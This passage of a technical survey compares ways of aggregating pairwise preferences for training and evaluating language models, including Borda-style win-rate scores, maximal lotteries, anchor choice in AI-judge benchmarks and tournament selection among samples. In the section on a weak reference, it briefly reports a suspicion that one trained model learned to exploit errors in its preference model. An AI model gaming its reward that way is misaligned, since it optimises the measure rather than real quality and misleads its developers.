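
### Narrow wins and wide wins

Jamieson and colleagues defend the Borda choice with an example. Suppose people compare ten T-shirt designs in pairs. Design 1 beats each of the other nine with probability 0.51, so it is the Condorcet winner. Design 2 beats design 1 with probability 0.49 but beats the remaining eight every time. Design 1's mean win rate against the other nine designs is 0.51, and design 2's is about 0.94. Jamieson and colleagues think design 2 should clearly win.

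They add that the Borda choice is less sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. If 101 separate people vote on each pair, the chance that design 1 wins all nine of its votes is below 1%. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 13,000 votes per pair. Design 2's lead in mean win rate is large enough that a few votes per pair would usually reveal it.

The example is persuasive partly because the majority for design 1 is so small. The same figures arise if 51% of people rank design 1 first and design 2 second, while the other 49% rank design 2 first and design 1 last. If the first group grows to 89%, design 2 still has the higher mean win rate, 0.90 against 0.89, even though 89% of people consider design 1 the best of the ten. Design 1 scores higher only when the first group exceeds 90%.

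This is the most extreme case possible with ten options and a uniform reference, provided that each rater has a strict and consistent order. A rater who prefers y to z can give y at most n − 1 more Borda points than z, where n is the number of options. A rater who prefers z to y gives z at least one more point. If a share p of raters prefer y to z, y can therefore lead only if

p(n − 1) > 1 − p, or p > 1/n.

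With three responses, fewer than two-thirds of raters can prefer another response to the top scorer. With 16, the limit rises to almost 94%, so the score protects majorities less when there are more candidates.

Whether design 2 is the better choice at 89% depends on how much the other 11% dislike design 1, and win rates don't measure that. In the color example, suppose the three people who rank blue first value blue at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0, and the other two value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. Red then has an average value of 0.94 and blue 0.60. If the first three people valued red at 0.1 instead, red's average would be 0.46 and blue would be the better choice, even though everyone's ranking would be the same.

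### When no response beats all the others

There is always a top-scoring response, even when there is no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues calculated how quickly the probability of having a Condorcet winner falls as n grows when raters rank n responses at random, using the same model as in their theorem about cycles. With three raters, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling n roughly halves it. With many raters, it falls almost as fast as 1/n. These rates leave out logarithmic factors, and they hold even if some responses are more popular than others, as long as the differences in popularity stay within fixed bounds.

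*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) compared 136 ways for a search engine to order web pages, each based on a single feature such as PageRank, and used simulated clicks to decide which ordering won. When the simulated users kept reading after finding a relevant page, no ordering beat all the others, so there was no Condorcet winner. The chance that a random subset of the orderings had one fell rapidly as the subset grew. Under two other models of how users click, the full set did have a Condorcet winner.

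This argument works against a rule that picks only Condorcet winners, but not against maximal lotteries, which always exist. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium policy is a mixture exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that this mixture includes at least three responses if no pair is tied.

Kim and colleagues note that maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, the requirement that a response should not become less likely when raters move it up their rankings. The Borda rule satisfies it. Suppose y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each with probability 0.6. The maximal lottery then gives each response a third of the time. If more raters come to prefer y1 to y2, raising that probability to 0.7, the lottery gives y3 half the time and y1 and y2 a quarter of the time each. Because y2 now loses to y1 more often, the lottery must include more of y3 to stop y1 from beating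 it more than half the time. Under a uniform reference, the score of y1 rises from 0.50 to 0.53, as expected.

### How much average utility each choice can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compare the two rules by how well each serves raters on average. They assume that each rater assigns every response y a utility u(y) between 0 and 1, and prefers y to y' with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(y'))), where β measures how reliably raters choose the response they value more. Each rater thus follows a Bradley-Terry model, but utilities differ between raters, so the pooled preferences can still form cycles.

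The distortion of a rule is the highest average utility of any response divided by the average utility of what the rule chooses, in the worst possible population and with unlimited votes. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best response. For maximal lotteries, the distortion is

K = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound of K² for the Borda rule. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove a bound of 2K, which is lower when β is above about 3.8. The last column of the table uses the lower of the two bounds.

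| β | Chance that a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

When β is 5, the Borda choice has at least 20% of the best possible average utility, and the maximal lottery has at least 39%. Gölz and colleagues also show that Borda's distortion is at least about β when β is large, so the gap between the rules isn't just a result of loose proofs.

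Some loss is unavoidable when each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose a small minority values one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority values the special response at 0 and everything else slightly above 0. The minority's preference is much stronger, but the logistic function flattens out, so the preference doesn't shift the vote in proportion to its strength. With the right group sizes, every pair splits 50-50 and no rule can identify the special response. When β is 5, that response can have up to 2.53 times the average utility of the others.

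A Condorcet winner also has a better guarantee than the Borda choice when β is large. Alipour and Goyal show that the winner of any majority vote between two responses has at least 1/K of the loser's average utility. A Condorcet winner beats every other response, including the one with the highest average utility, so its average utility is at least 1/K of the highest.

These results are about worst cases, so they don't show which rule does better in a typical population. Alipour and Goyal also point out that distortion compares ratios of utility, while the raters in the model respond to differences. For example, suppose every rater values one response at 0.1 and another at 0.01. The first is ten times as good by ratio, but when β is 5, the second still gets 39% of the votes.

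The Borda bounds hold for any reference that gives every candidate some weight, provided the developer can choose any response in the reference. They can fail if training must keep the policy close to a starting model that almost never gives the reference's most common response. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of reward-based training can then grow exponentially with β, while the equilibrium method's bound of K still holds under the same restriction.

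In a numerical example of their construction, let β be 10, and let the reference consist almost entirely of a response r, while the policy can give only u or v. Two raters in every 10,000 value v at 1 and the other responses at 0. The rest value r at 1, u at 0.1 and v at 0. Both u and v almost always lose to r, but v wins slightly more often, with a probability of 0.000245 against 0.000223 for u, so v has the higher score. Yet u has 500 times the average utility of v and would win a direct vote against it with 73%.

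### A response that loses every duel

The score can pass over a Condorcet winner, but it can't put a Condorcet loser first if the reference contains only candidates. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses every head-to-head comparison by majority. Call it y. Its score is

s_μ(y) = μ(y)/2 + Σ μ(z) P(y ≻ z),

where the sum runs over the other candidates z. Every P(y ≻ z) is below 1/2, so the score is below 1/2 unless the reference consists of y alone. Since the reference's own responses average 1/2, at least one of them scores 1/2 or more and ranks above y. If the reference does consist of y alone, y scores exactly 1/2 and every other candidate scores more.

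*Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules* (2025) gives a similar averaging argument for the Borda count. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner scores above 1/2 unless the reference consists only of that response, so it can't come last.

Some familiar voting rules lack this protection. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) describes 21 voters who rank three candidates. Eight rank them A, B, C, seven rank them B, C, A, and six rank them C, B, A. A has the most first places and wins under plurality voting, although 13 voters prefer B to A and 13 prefer C to A. The Borda count gives B 28 points, C 19 and A 16. Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein showed in 1976 that among rules that award fixed points for each place in a ranking, only the Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser.

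The guarantee no longer holds when the reference is outside the candidate set. In the earlier example with a single outside opponent, one of the two candidates had the higher score even though 90% of raters preferred the other. Because there are only two candidates, the top scorer is a Condorcet loser.

### How often the winners coincide

Zoghi and colleagues used their search data to measure how often different definitions of the winner agree. In random subsets of the 136 orderings, they identified the Borda winner, the Copeland winner and the equilibrium policy. The Copeland winner beats the most opponents, and is the Condorcet winner if there is one. The Borda winner was also a Copeland winner in 51% of the subsets. The equilibrium policy used the Borda winner in 78% of the subsets and a Copeland winner in 99.94%.

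Many of the subsets outside the 51% had no Condorcet winner, and the Borda rule missed one in at most 22% of all subsets. This limit follows from the 78%. If a subset has a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always picks it, so a Borda winner that isn't the Condorcet winner can't count as a match. The 78% overstates the agreement between the Borda rule and the equilibrium, though, because it counts a match even when the policy very rarely picks the Borda winner.

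The figures come from simulated clicks on search results, using the click model under which the full set had no Condorcet winner. Rates for language model responses could be quite different.

### Margins or majorities, one answer or several

The dispute is partly about whether the size of a victory should count. Alipour and Goyal call Copeland's rule "majoritarian" and the Borda rule "compromise-based", and describe a long debate between Mathias Risse, who defended Copeland, and Donald Saari, who defended Borda. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda rule rewards broad acceptability, so it favors responses that no large group strongly objects to. They also report the standard criticism that this can favor bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Neither side can settle the matter with examples alone, because the Borda choice in the T-shirt example looks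 like a sensible compromise at 51% but like a minority veto at 89%.

The dispute is also about whether the policy should give one answer or several. A mixture can reflect disagreement that a single top-scoring response can't, but a maximal lottery mixes only when there is no Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues point out that if 50.1% of raters prefer one of two responses, the maximal lottery gives that response every time, just as the Borda rule does. In the color example, the maximal lottery always gives blue, which two of the five people rank last.

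Kim and colleagues would prefer each response to appear roughly as often as raters rank it first. Pairwise probabilities don't contain enough information to do this exactly. If half of the raters rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a, every pair splits 50-50 and nobody ranks b first. If raters are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, every pair again splits 50-50, but a third of them rank b first. A general preference model is the same for both populations, so the win-rate scores and maximal lotteries computed from it are also the same.

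## Experiments on the choice of reference

Most experiments on the choice of reference score whole models. A benchmark gives every model the same prompts, and an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of one fixed model, the anchor. A model's score is its win rate against the anchor over all prompts. In these experiments, anchors that are much stronger or much weaker than the other models produce the least reliable rankings. The problem is worse for single responses, because their scores don't average over prompts.

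### Twenty-two anchors on one benchmark

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) tested 22 models as anchors on Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of 750 difficult prompts. Five judges each compared all 231 pairs of models on every prompt, for a total of over 850,000 comparisons. The researchers fitted a ranking to all of each judge's comparisons, then ranked the models again using only the comparisons with each anchor in turn.

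To measure how well an anchor reproduced the full ranking, they used Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, with a tau of 0.957, or 5 of the 231 pairs reversed. The worst was o3, with a tau of 0.818, or 21 pairs reversed.

The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, was almost as bad, with a correlation of 0.827. The correlations form an inverted U when plotted against the anchor's rank, with the best anchors in the middle. o3 was the worst anchor under all five judges, with correlations as low as 0.662. The pattern recurred on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, where 11 models served as anchors. The best two anchors reversed one pair of models out of 55, while Falcon 40B Instruct, an early open model,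 reversed 11.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena. Agreement was much lower, averaging 0.480 across anchors with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and o3 was again the worst anchor, with 0.324. The gap between the best and worst anchors ranged from 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge. The gap between the best and worst judges, using full rankings, was 0.18. The researchers conclude that choosing an anchor matters about as much as choosing a judge. Comparing these gaps exaggerates the effect of the anchor, since the best and worst of 22 anchors will usually lie further apart than the best and worst of five judges. But the standard deviations, about 0.07 across judges and 0.04 to 0.07 across anchors, support the conclusion.

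### Why middling anchors separate models best

On a single prompt, win-or-loss verdicts split the other 21 models into those that beat the anchor and those that lose to it. If 10 beat it and 11 lose, the verdicts separate 10 × 11 = 110 of the 210 pairs. If only one model beats the anchor, they separate 20 pairs, and if none does, they separate none. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the anchor, the verdicts separate no pairs on those prompts.

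Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share of any anchor. The share can exceed the 52% in the calculation above partly because the judge also distinguished slight wins from clear ones. Differences in this share accounted for 59% of the variance in how well the anchors reproduced the full ranking.

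Uninformative prompts increase the number of prompts a benchmark needs. The table shows how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better than another, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The first column shows how the informative prompts divide between the two models.

| Split of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
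|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60–40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65–35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70–30 | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75–25 | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are enough to reliably detect a 60–40 split with either anchor, but not a 55–45 split, even with the best one. With an average anchor, a test that uses the strength of each verdict reduces the number of prompts needed for the 55–45 split from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than the benchmark has.

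Adding prompts does not fully compensate for a bad anchor. As the number of prompts rose from 50 to 750, the average anchor's agreement with human votes increased, roughly matching that of the full comparison at about 600 prompts. With o3 as the anchor, agreement stayed far lower. Bad anchors are easy to spot. A trial with ten prompts and a handful of models consistently placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative anchors.

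Whether an anchor is middling depends on the models being compared. To rank leading models, a developer needs an anchor of about their level and has to replace it as the models improve.

### Conflicting preferences in AI judges

A bad anchor can mislead even without noise if the judge's preferences are not transitive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for non-transitive preferences on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. For each prompt, a judge compared each pair of answers from three models in both orders. The researchers averaged the two preference probabilities for each pair and treated an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

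They used two measures. The first is the percentage of prompts on which no ranking, even one with ties, fits the three results. These include cycles and cases where A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C. The second, soft non-transitivity deviation, measures how far the probabilities depart from a Bradley-Terry model. They use that model to predict each pair's probability from the other two pairs, then average the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities, which is zero when they agree.

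The table shows the results for GPT-4-Turbo on four sets of models. The middle column repeats the first measure with the tie rule removed, so essentially only cycles remain.

| Gaps in quality (A to B, B to C) | Results fit no ranking | Same, without ties | Soft deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| large, large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 0.112 |
| small, large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 0.122 |
| large, small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 0.134 |
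| small, small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 0.143 |

Cycles became more common as the models got closer in quality, but even in the last row they appeared on only 23 of 805 prompts. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave results that fit no ranking on 21% to 23% of prompts, however close the models were in quality.

Much of this seems to come from position bias that remains after averaging the two orders. On 67 of the 68 prompts behind the 8.45% figure, swapping the answers changed the winner of at least one pair. The answers to these prompts were probably also the closest in quality, so this overlap doesn't prove that position bias caused the conflicts. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's inconsistent criteria also contribute, but the one remaining prompt is weak evidence of that for this set of models.

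The researchers then compared 20 models in all possible pairs with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Averaged over all prompts, the win rates contained no cycles, but they departed from the Bradley-Terry model. For example, GPT-4-Turbo won half of its comparisons with GPT-4o, but it beat Claude-3-Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o beat Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time. The two GPT models therefore tie if either is the reference, but GPT-4-Turbo leads if Claude-3-Opus is the reference. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate can be as high as 1.8 percentage points, so the 4-point gap in this one example could be due to chance.

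The full rankings are better evidence. When each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two of these rankings put 61% of models in the same position. Both measures are strict, since a single swap of neighbors changes two positions. These figures are consistent with those of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who found that with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, even the worst anchor kept 91% of pairs in the same order as the full ranking.

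Xu and colleagues propose replacing the fixed baseline with a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models and a Bradley-Terry fit turns the results into a ranking. This raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%, and the Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3%, which for 20 models means 13 misordered pairs out of 190 instead of 17. Both rankings included a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, and this correction mattered more than the switch to a tournament. Without it, the fixed baseline misordered 35 pairs and the tournament 30.

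To reduce the number of matches in a full tournament, the researchers also designed a version that pairs each new model only with opponents of similar estimated strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes 5 matches instead of 20, and the rankings agreed with human votes almost as well as those from the full tournament.

### A weak reference in practice

The earlier example of two models that scored 0.990 and 0.982 against their initial model comes from a summarization experiment by Munos and colleagues. They trained 13 models from the same initial model and used PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger language model, to compare every pair on 2,000 samples. The model at 0.990 had the highest win rate against the initial model. They trained it on an ordinary reward by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained the model at 0.982, called MD1, against the geometric mixture,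 weighted mostly toward the current model. MD1 tied for sixth against the initial model, but it beat all 12 other trained models head-to-head, with a win rate of 59.8% against the RLHF model.

Sampling error alone could explain the gap of 0.008. The RLHF model lost 20 of its 2,000 comparisons with the initial model, and MD1 lost 36. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is 0.0037, so the gap is 2.2 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time for one pair of models, but there are 78 pairs among the 13 models.

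However, sampling error is a poor explanation for the conflict with the head-to-head result, which is almost nine standard errors away from a tie. Under a Bradley-Terry model, MD1's lead over the RLHF model would imply that MD1 had only about 40% of their combined 56 losses to the initial model, or 23 losses. It actually had 36, which is 3.7 standard deviations higher. Perhaps only a model's worst summaries lose to an opponent as weak as the initial model. The win rate would then measure how rarely a model fails, and MD1 may write better summaries most of the time but fail slightly more often.

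Other pairs have the same problem. The ranking by win rate against the initial model disagrees with the head-to-head result for 17 of the 78 pairs. In nine of these, the head-to-head winner's win rate exceeds 50% by more than 2.3 points, which the paper gives as an upper bound on its 95% margin of error.

One of the 13 models had the initial model as its fixed opponent throughout training. It lost to all the others, and even against the initial model it had the lowest win rate, 0.943. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit errors in the smaller preference model used for training. But that can't be the whole explanation, because it also did worse than MD1 on the quantity it was trained to maximize. It scores 0.933 against the initial model and MD1 scores 0.986 in their other table, which uses the smaller preference model and includes the penalty for drifting from the initial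 model. The reward may also have stopped distinguishing good summaries from mediocre ones once nearly all of them beat the initial model. All the models trained with preferences shared training settings, and different settings might have helped this one.

### From whole models to single responses

The reasoning about informative comparisons applies to single responses because it works prompt by prompt. A reference response that beats every candidate, or loses to every candidate, can't rank them if the judge only names a winner. The advice to choose a middling anchor is less useful here. A model in the middle of a leaderboard still answers some prompts much better or worse than the candidates do, and even o3 Mini failed to separate 39% of the model pairs on an average prompt. A benchmark can make up for this on its other prompts, but a single response has only one prompt, so its score needs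 several reference responses or a preference model that outputs reliable probabilities.

The absence of cycles among models also doesn't rule out cycles among single responses. Xu and colleagues found cycles on individual prompts, and these disappeared only when they averaged over all 805. Candidates sampled from one policy are also likely to be closer in quality than models on a leaderboard, and close comparisons produced the most cycles.

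In *QUEST* (2026), Xie, Lin and colleagues used a reference that was too strong. They were training a model to research questions on the web and write reports. A stronger teacher model wrote one reference report for each question, and a judge gave the trained model's report 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Early in training, nearly every report lost, so the scores were too close to zero to use for selecting training examples or as a reward. Scoring reports without a reference had failed in the opposite way, with about half of the scores near the maximum.

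Their solution was to keep a reference report but measure how close the new report came to it. The judge reads both and scores each from 0 to 10 on a list of criteria, which the developers combine into totals J and J_ref between 0 and 1. The new report's score is

J / (J + J_ref).

A report with a total of 0.72 against a reference with 0.80 scores 0.474, whereas the earlier method would have recorded a loss. For training, Xie and colleagues convert these scores into five reward levels, from 0 for scores below 0.425 to 1 for scores of at least 0.5. The formula has the same form as a Bradley-Terry probability with log J as the reward, so it adds an assumption about how quality translates into a score. The score also doesn't estimate how many raters would prefer the report.

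### Using several references

Averaging over several anchors makes a ranking depend less on any one of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues added anchors in random order and found that agreement with the full ranking rose and varied less. Agreement must reach 1 when all 22 models are anchors, because both rankings then use the same comparisons. Agreement averaged about 0.92 with a single random anchor, so adding more could raise it by at most about 0.08. It was 0.82 with the strongest model as the anchor, so switching from that model to a random one brought a larger gain, about 0.10.

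*DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for models that build interactive dashboards, uses every model as a reference for the others. Ranking its eight models by average win rate gave the same order as a Bradley-Terry fit. This agreement is weak evidence of transitive preferences, because a Bradley-Terry fit always ranks by win rate when every pair is compared equally often. The benchmark is close to that case, with 3,325 of the 3,360 comparisons needed to cover every pair on all 120 tasks.

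*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) scores answers to single questions using references at three levels: a weak, a medium and a strong anchor model. The judge compares each answer with each anchor's answer in both orders, which gives a separate score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for each anchor.

Suppose a Bradley-Terry model holds and the three anchors have rewards of −4, 0 and 4. When a candidate's reward rises by a small δ, its average score over the three anchors rises by 0.095δ if the candidate starts at 0 and by 0.089δ if it starts at 4 or −4. With the medium anchor alone, the score would rise by 0.25δ and 0.018δ respectively. Using all three anchors is therefore worse for candidates known to be near the medium anchor, but much better when their quality is unknown or likely to change.

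Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained models with rewards based on comparing each response with several references. For each prompt, a fixed policy wrote eight anchor responses, and the reward for a new response was proportional to the number of anchors it beat. This reward is the win-rate score computed from verdicts instead of probabilities. The comparison method used the judge's probability that the new response beat a single response from the current policy. With the larger of two judges and a policy that reasoned before answering, the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 39.4% with the eight anchors and 35.8% with the single reference.

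The experiment changed the number of references, the policy that wrote them, and whether scores used verdicts or probabilities all at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the probabilities, which are often close to 0 or 1 when a judge reasons before deciding. Such probabilities provide little more information per comparison than verdicts do, so scoring with them requires more reference responses.

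They also varied the number of anchors. Most of the benefit came with the first 8 or 16, and 256 anchors did no better or slightly worse. They suspect that large sets contain many similar responses. Similar responses would explain a plateau, but they shouldn't make an estimated win rate less accurate, so the slight decline may be chance. A score from eight independent verdicts can have a standard error of up to 0.18. Training seems to work despite that much noise in individual rewards, perhaps because it averages over many responses.

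Finally, they compared fixed anchors with a method that scores the current policy's eight samples for each prompt against each other. They argue that fixed anchors are more stable, since a response's reward doesn't fall merely because the policy has improved. The results favor fixed anchors only modestly. Across two judge sizes and policies with and without reasoning, fixed anchors did better in all four cases on a version of Arena-Hard, by 0.2 to 2.0 points, but in only two on AlpacaEval 2. They present fixed anchors as requiring less computation, but that depends on how many are used. With eight samples per prompt, eight anchors require 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs of samples requires 28.

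## Choosing the best of several samples and rewarding samples in training

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both require judging which responses are better in a batch that one model wrote to one prompt. The batch can serve as its own reference, so that each response's score is the share of the others it beats. The developer doesn't have to prepare outside responses for comparison, and each response is compared with others of similar quality, which is where comparisons separate responses best. But a response's score depends on which other responses happen to be in the batch, and the average score is always 1/2, regardless of the batch's quality.

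### What each method costs

The table shows how many comparisons each of four methods needs to choose among n candidates. Running a judge on each pair in both orders doubles every figure.

| Method | Comparisons | 16 candidates | 64 candidates | Rounds for 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference of K = 25 responses | nK | 400 | 1,600 | 1 |
| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 120 | 2,016 | 1 |
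| Pivots, with k = 3 | at most n + k(n − k) + k(k − 1)/2 | 58 | 250 | 2 |
| Knockout | n − 1 | 15 | 63 | 4 |

Comparing n samples with K fixed reference responses takes fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs of samples only when n is more than about twice K. The difference matters for judges that read two responses together, but not for the embedding model of Zhang and colleagues.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, designed the pivot method for choosing among long attempts at a task, such as a coding agent's full record of its work. It has three steps:

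1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each one with its two neighbors. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so position bias cancels on average.
2. Make the k candidates with the best average results the pivots.
3. Compare every candidate with every pivot, skipping pairs already compared in the ring, and return the candidate with the highest average over all its comparisons.

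Methods that make fewer comparisons can take longer. A judge can compare all pairs at the same time, but the pivot method has to finish the ring before it can choose the pivots, and a knockout has to finish each round before starting the next. *Mid-Harness* (2026), which chooses the next action for an agent working in a computer terminal, compares all six pairs of its four candidates in parallel. With so few candidates, pivots would save few comparisons.

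A knockout tournament also identifies only a winner. Rejection sampling that keeps the best few responses requires a ranking, and training with rewards requires a numerical score for every response.

The pivot method gives every candidate an average, but over different opponents. A pivot meets every other candidate, while a non-pivot meets only the pivots and at most two others. Suppose there are 20 candidates, three of them pivots, and that one pivot and one non-pivot are equally good. Each ties with the other and with the remaining two pivots, and beats each of the other 16 candidates with probability 0.7. The pivot averages 0.67, but the non-pivot averages 0.58 because most of its opponents are pivots. So a strong candidate that drew two strong neighbors in the ring is at a disadvantage for the rest of the tournament.

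### A losing candidate can decide the winner

When the candidates serve as each other's reference, adding a candidate can change which of the others ranks highest. In the running example, a beats b with probability 0.6 and c with probability 0.55, and b beats c with probability 0.9. If the batch contains only a and b, a wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If it also contains c, b wins with an average of 0.65 against its two rivals, even though a is still preferred to b with probability 0.6. Candidate a averages 0.575 and c averages 0.275.

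In larger batches, the result depends on how many copies of each response the model happens to produce. The total for one copy of a response is the sum of its win probabilities against the rest of the batch. Each copy of a or b in the batch moves the difference between a's total and b's total by 0.1 in favor of a, and each copy of c moves it by 0.35 in favor of b. In a batch of eight, a therefore has the higher total if there is at most one c, and b does if there are two or more. If the model writes c 20% of the time, about half of all batches of eight contain two or more copies of c, so with the same model, prompt and judge, a would rank above b in about half of the batches and below it in the other half.

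A fixed reference avoids this, because a candidate's score doesn't depend on the other candidates. Against the uniform reference used earlier, b scores 0.60 and a scores 0.55 whether or not c is in the batch. This makes the choice consistent but not necessarily right, since b still has the higher score when a and b are the only candidates, even though 60% of raters prefer a. The reference responses also have to stay the same from batch to batch, because drawing new ones each time brings back some of the randomness.

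A developer who has already compared all pairs can also, without further comparisons, drop the candidate with the lowest average, recalculate the averages among the rest and repeat until one remains. In the example, this removes c and then b, leaving a. If some candidate beats every other by majority, this procedure always finds it, because its average is never the lowest.

A knockout decided by majority also picks a, whatever the bracket. But if a single random rater decides each match and the bracket is random, b wins 45% of the time, a 42% and c 13%. Asking more raters about each match reduces noise, but here it also shifts the choice from b, which has the larger margins, to a, which wins a majority against each of the others.

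### When counting wins finds a good response

Suppose each response is either acceptable or not, and a judge compares every pair. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, prove that the response with the most wins is acceptable if at least one response is acceptable and the judge picks the acceptable response in every pair that has exactly one. The judge's verdicts on the other pairs can be arbitrary, even cyclic.

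To prove this, let the batch contain G acceptable responses and B unacceptable ones. Each acceptable response beats all the unacceptable ones, so it has at least B wins. Each unacceptable response loses to all the acceptable ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins, all against other unacceptable responses. The response with the most wins must therefore be acceptable.

The argument holds only if each victory counts as one win, whatever the margin. If a is the only acceptable response in the running example, the majority is right about both mixed pairs and a has two wins to b's one, but averaging the probabilities would still select b. If only one of n responses is acceptable, averaging is guaranteed to select it only if it beats each of the others with a probability above (n − 1)/n, which is 15/16 for a batch of 16. This threshold comes from the worst case, in which one unacceptable response always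 beats the other unacceptable ones.

Being right about every mixed pair is a demanding condition. Suppose the model writes an acceptable response 20% of the time and the developer wants to select one 95% of the time. The theorem of Hanneke and colleagues then requires 19 samples and a judge that makes a mixed-pair error on at most about one in 6,800 random pairs. Real judges make far more errors than this, but they don't need to meet the condition, because a good response can lose a few comparisons and still have the most wins.

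Hanneke and colleagues also show that comparisons can succeed where yes-or-no scores fail. Suppose the order of the responses to each prompt is known, but the line between acceptable and unacceptable falls at a different, unknown place for every prompt. The known order is enough to pick the higher-ranked of two responses. Labeling each response acceptable or unacceptable requires guessing where the line is, and both candidates will often get the same label. A reward on a continuous scale could encode the order and avoid the problem in this example. They leave open whether such rewards always suffice.

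### Knockouts and leagues with an unreliable judge

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, allow the judge to make mistakes at random. They assume that the model writes a correct answer with probability at least p, and that the judge picks the correct answer from any mixed pair with probability at least q, where q is above 1/2. A knockout among N candidates, with the majority of K verdicts deciding each match, then fails with probability at most

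(1 − p)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ e^(−2K(q − 1/2)²).

The first term is the chance that no candidate is correct. The second bounds the chance that a particular correct candidate loses one of its matches in the bracket, of which it plays at most ⌈log₂ N⌉. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.7, then 16 candidates and 75 verdicts per match give an overall bound of about 4%, which requires 1,125 comparisons.

One verdict per match is also enough if there are more candidates. Let p_i be the probability that a candidate still in the tournament after i rounds is correct. The winner of the next match is correct if both players are, or if one is and the judge picks it, so

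p_(i+1) ≥ p_i + (2q − 1) p_i (1 − p_i).

If the success rate starts at 20%, this guarantees 53% with 16 candidates, 72% with 64 and 94% with 1,024. The rate approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows, even though the judge is wrong up to 30% of the time.

The paper's alternative to the knockout is a league, in which each candidate is compared with several randomly chosen rivals and the one with the highest average win rate is selected. Since the rivals come from the same model, this average estimates the win-rate score with that model as the reference. Given enough samples and comparisons, the league succeeds if the model can write some correct answer that scores higher than every incorrect answer. The judge may then be systematically wrong about some pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, which the knockout theorem doesn't allow.

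Neither assumption implies the other. In the running example, suppose the model writes a, b and c equally often. If only a is correct, the knockout's assumption holds because a beats both of the others, but the league's assumption fails because a large league selects b. If only b is correct, the league's assumption holds because b has the highest score, but the knockout's assumption fails because a beats b.

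The league's guarantee is very loose. Even if the best correct answer's score is 0.2 higher than any incorrect answer's, and the model often writes such an answer, the theorem requires about 2,500 candidates, each with 2,500 comparisons, to guarantee a 95% success rate. In practice, far fewer were useful. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using a mixture of two models from 2024. Accuracy rose from 45% to 53% with a league of 16 candidates and to 55% with a knockout of 64. With the same candidates, the two methods performed similarly, and neither was consistently better. The league's accuracy also stopped improving once each candidate had been compared with four or five of the other 15.

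The comparisons helped more on some subjects than on others. In engineering, accuracy kept rising with the number of candidates for all the models tested, but in philosophy it did so mainly for one model. Chen and colleagues suggest that a judge can find a mistake by comparing two chains of reasoning, but that comparing two answers doesn't supply a fact the judge doesn't know.

### Tournaments on real tasks

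Kwok and colleagues tested the pivot method with 20 attempts per task on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of 89 tasks for agents working in a computer terminal.

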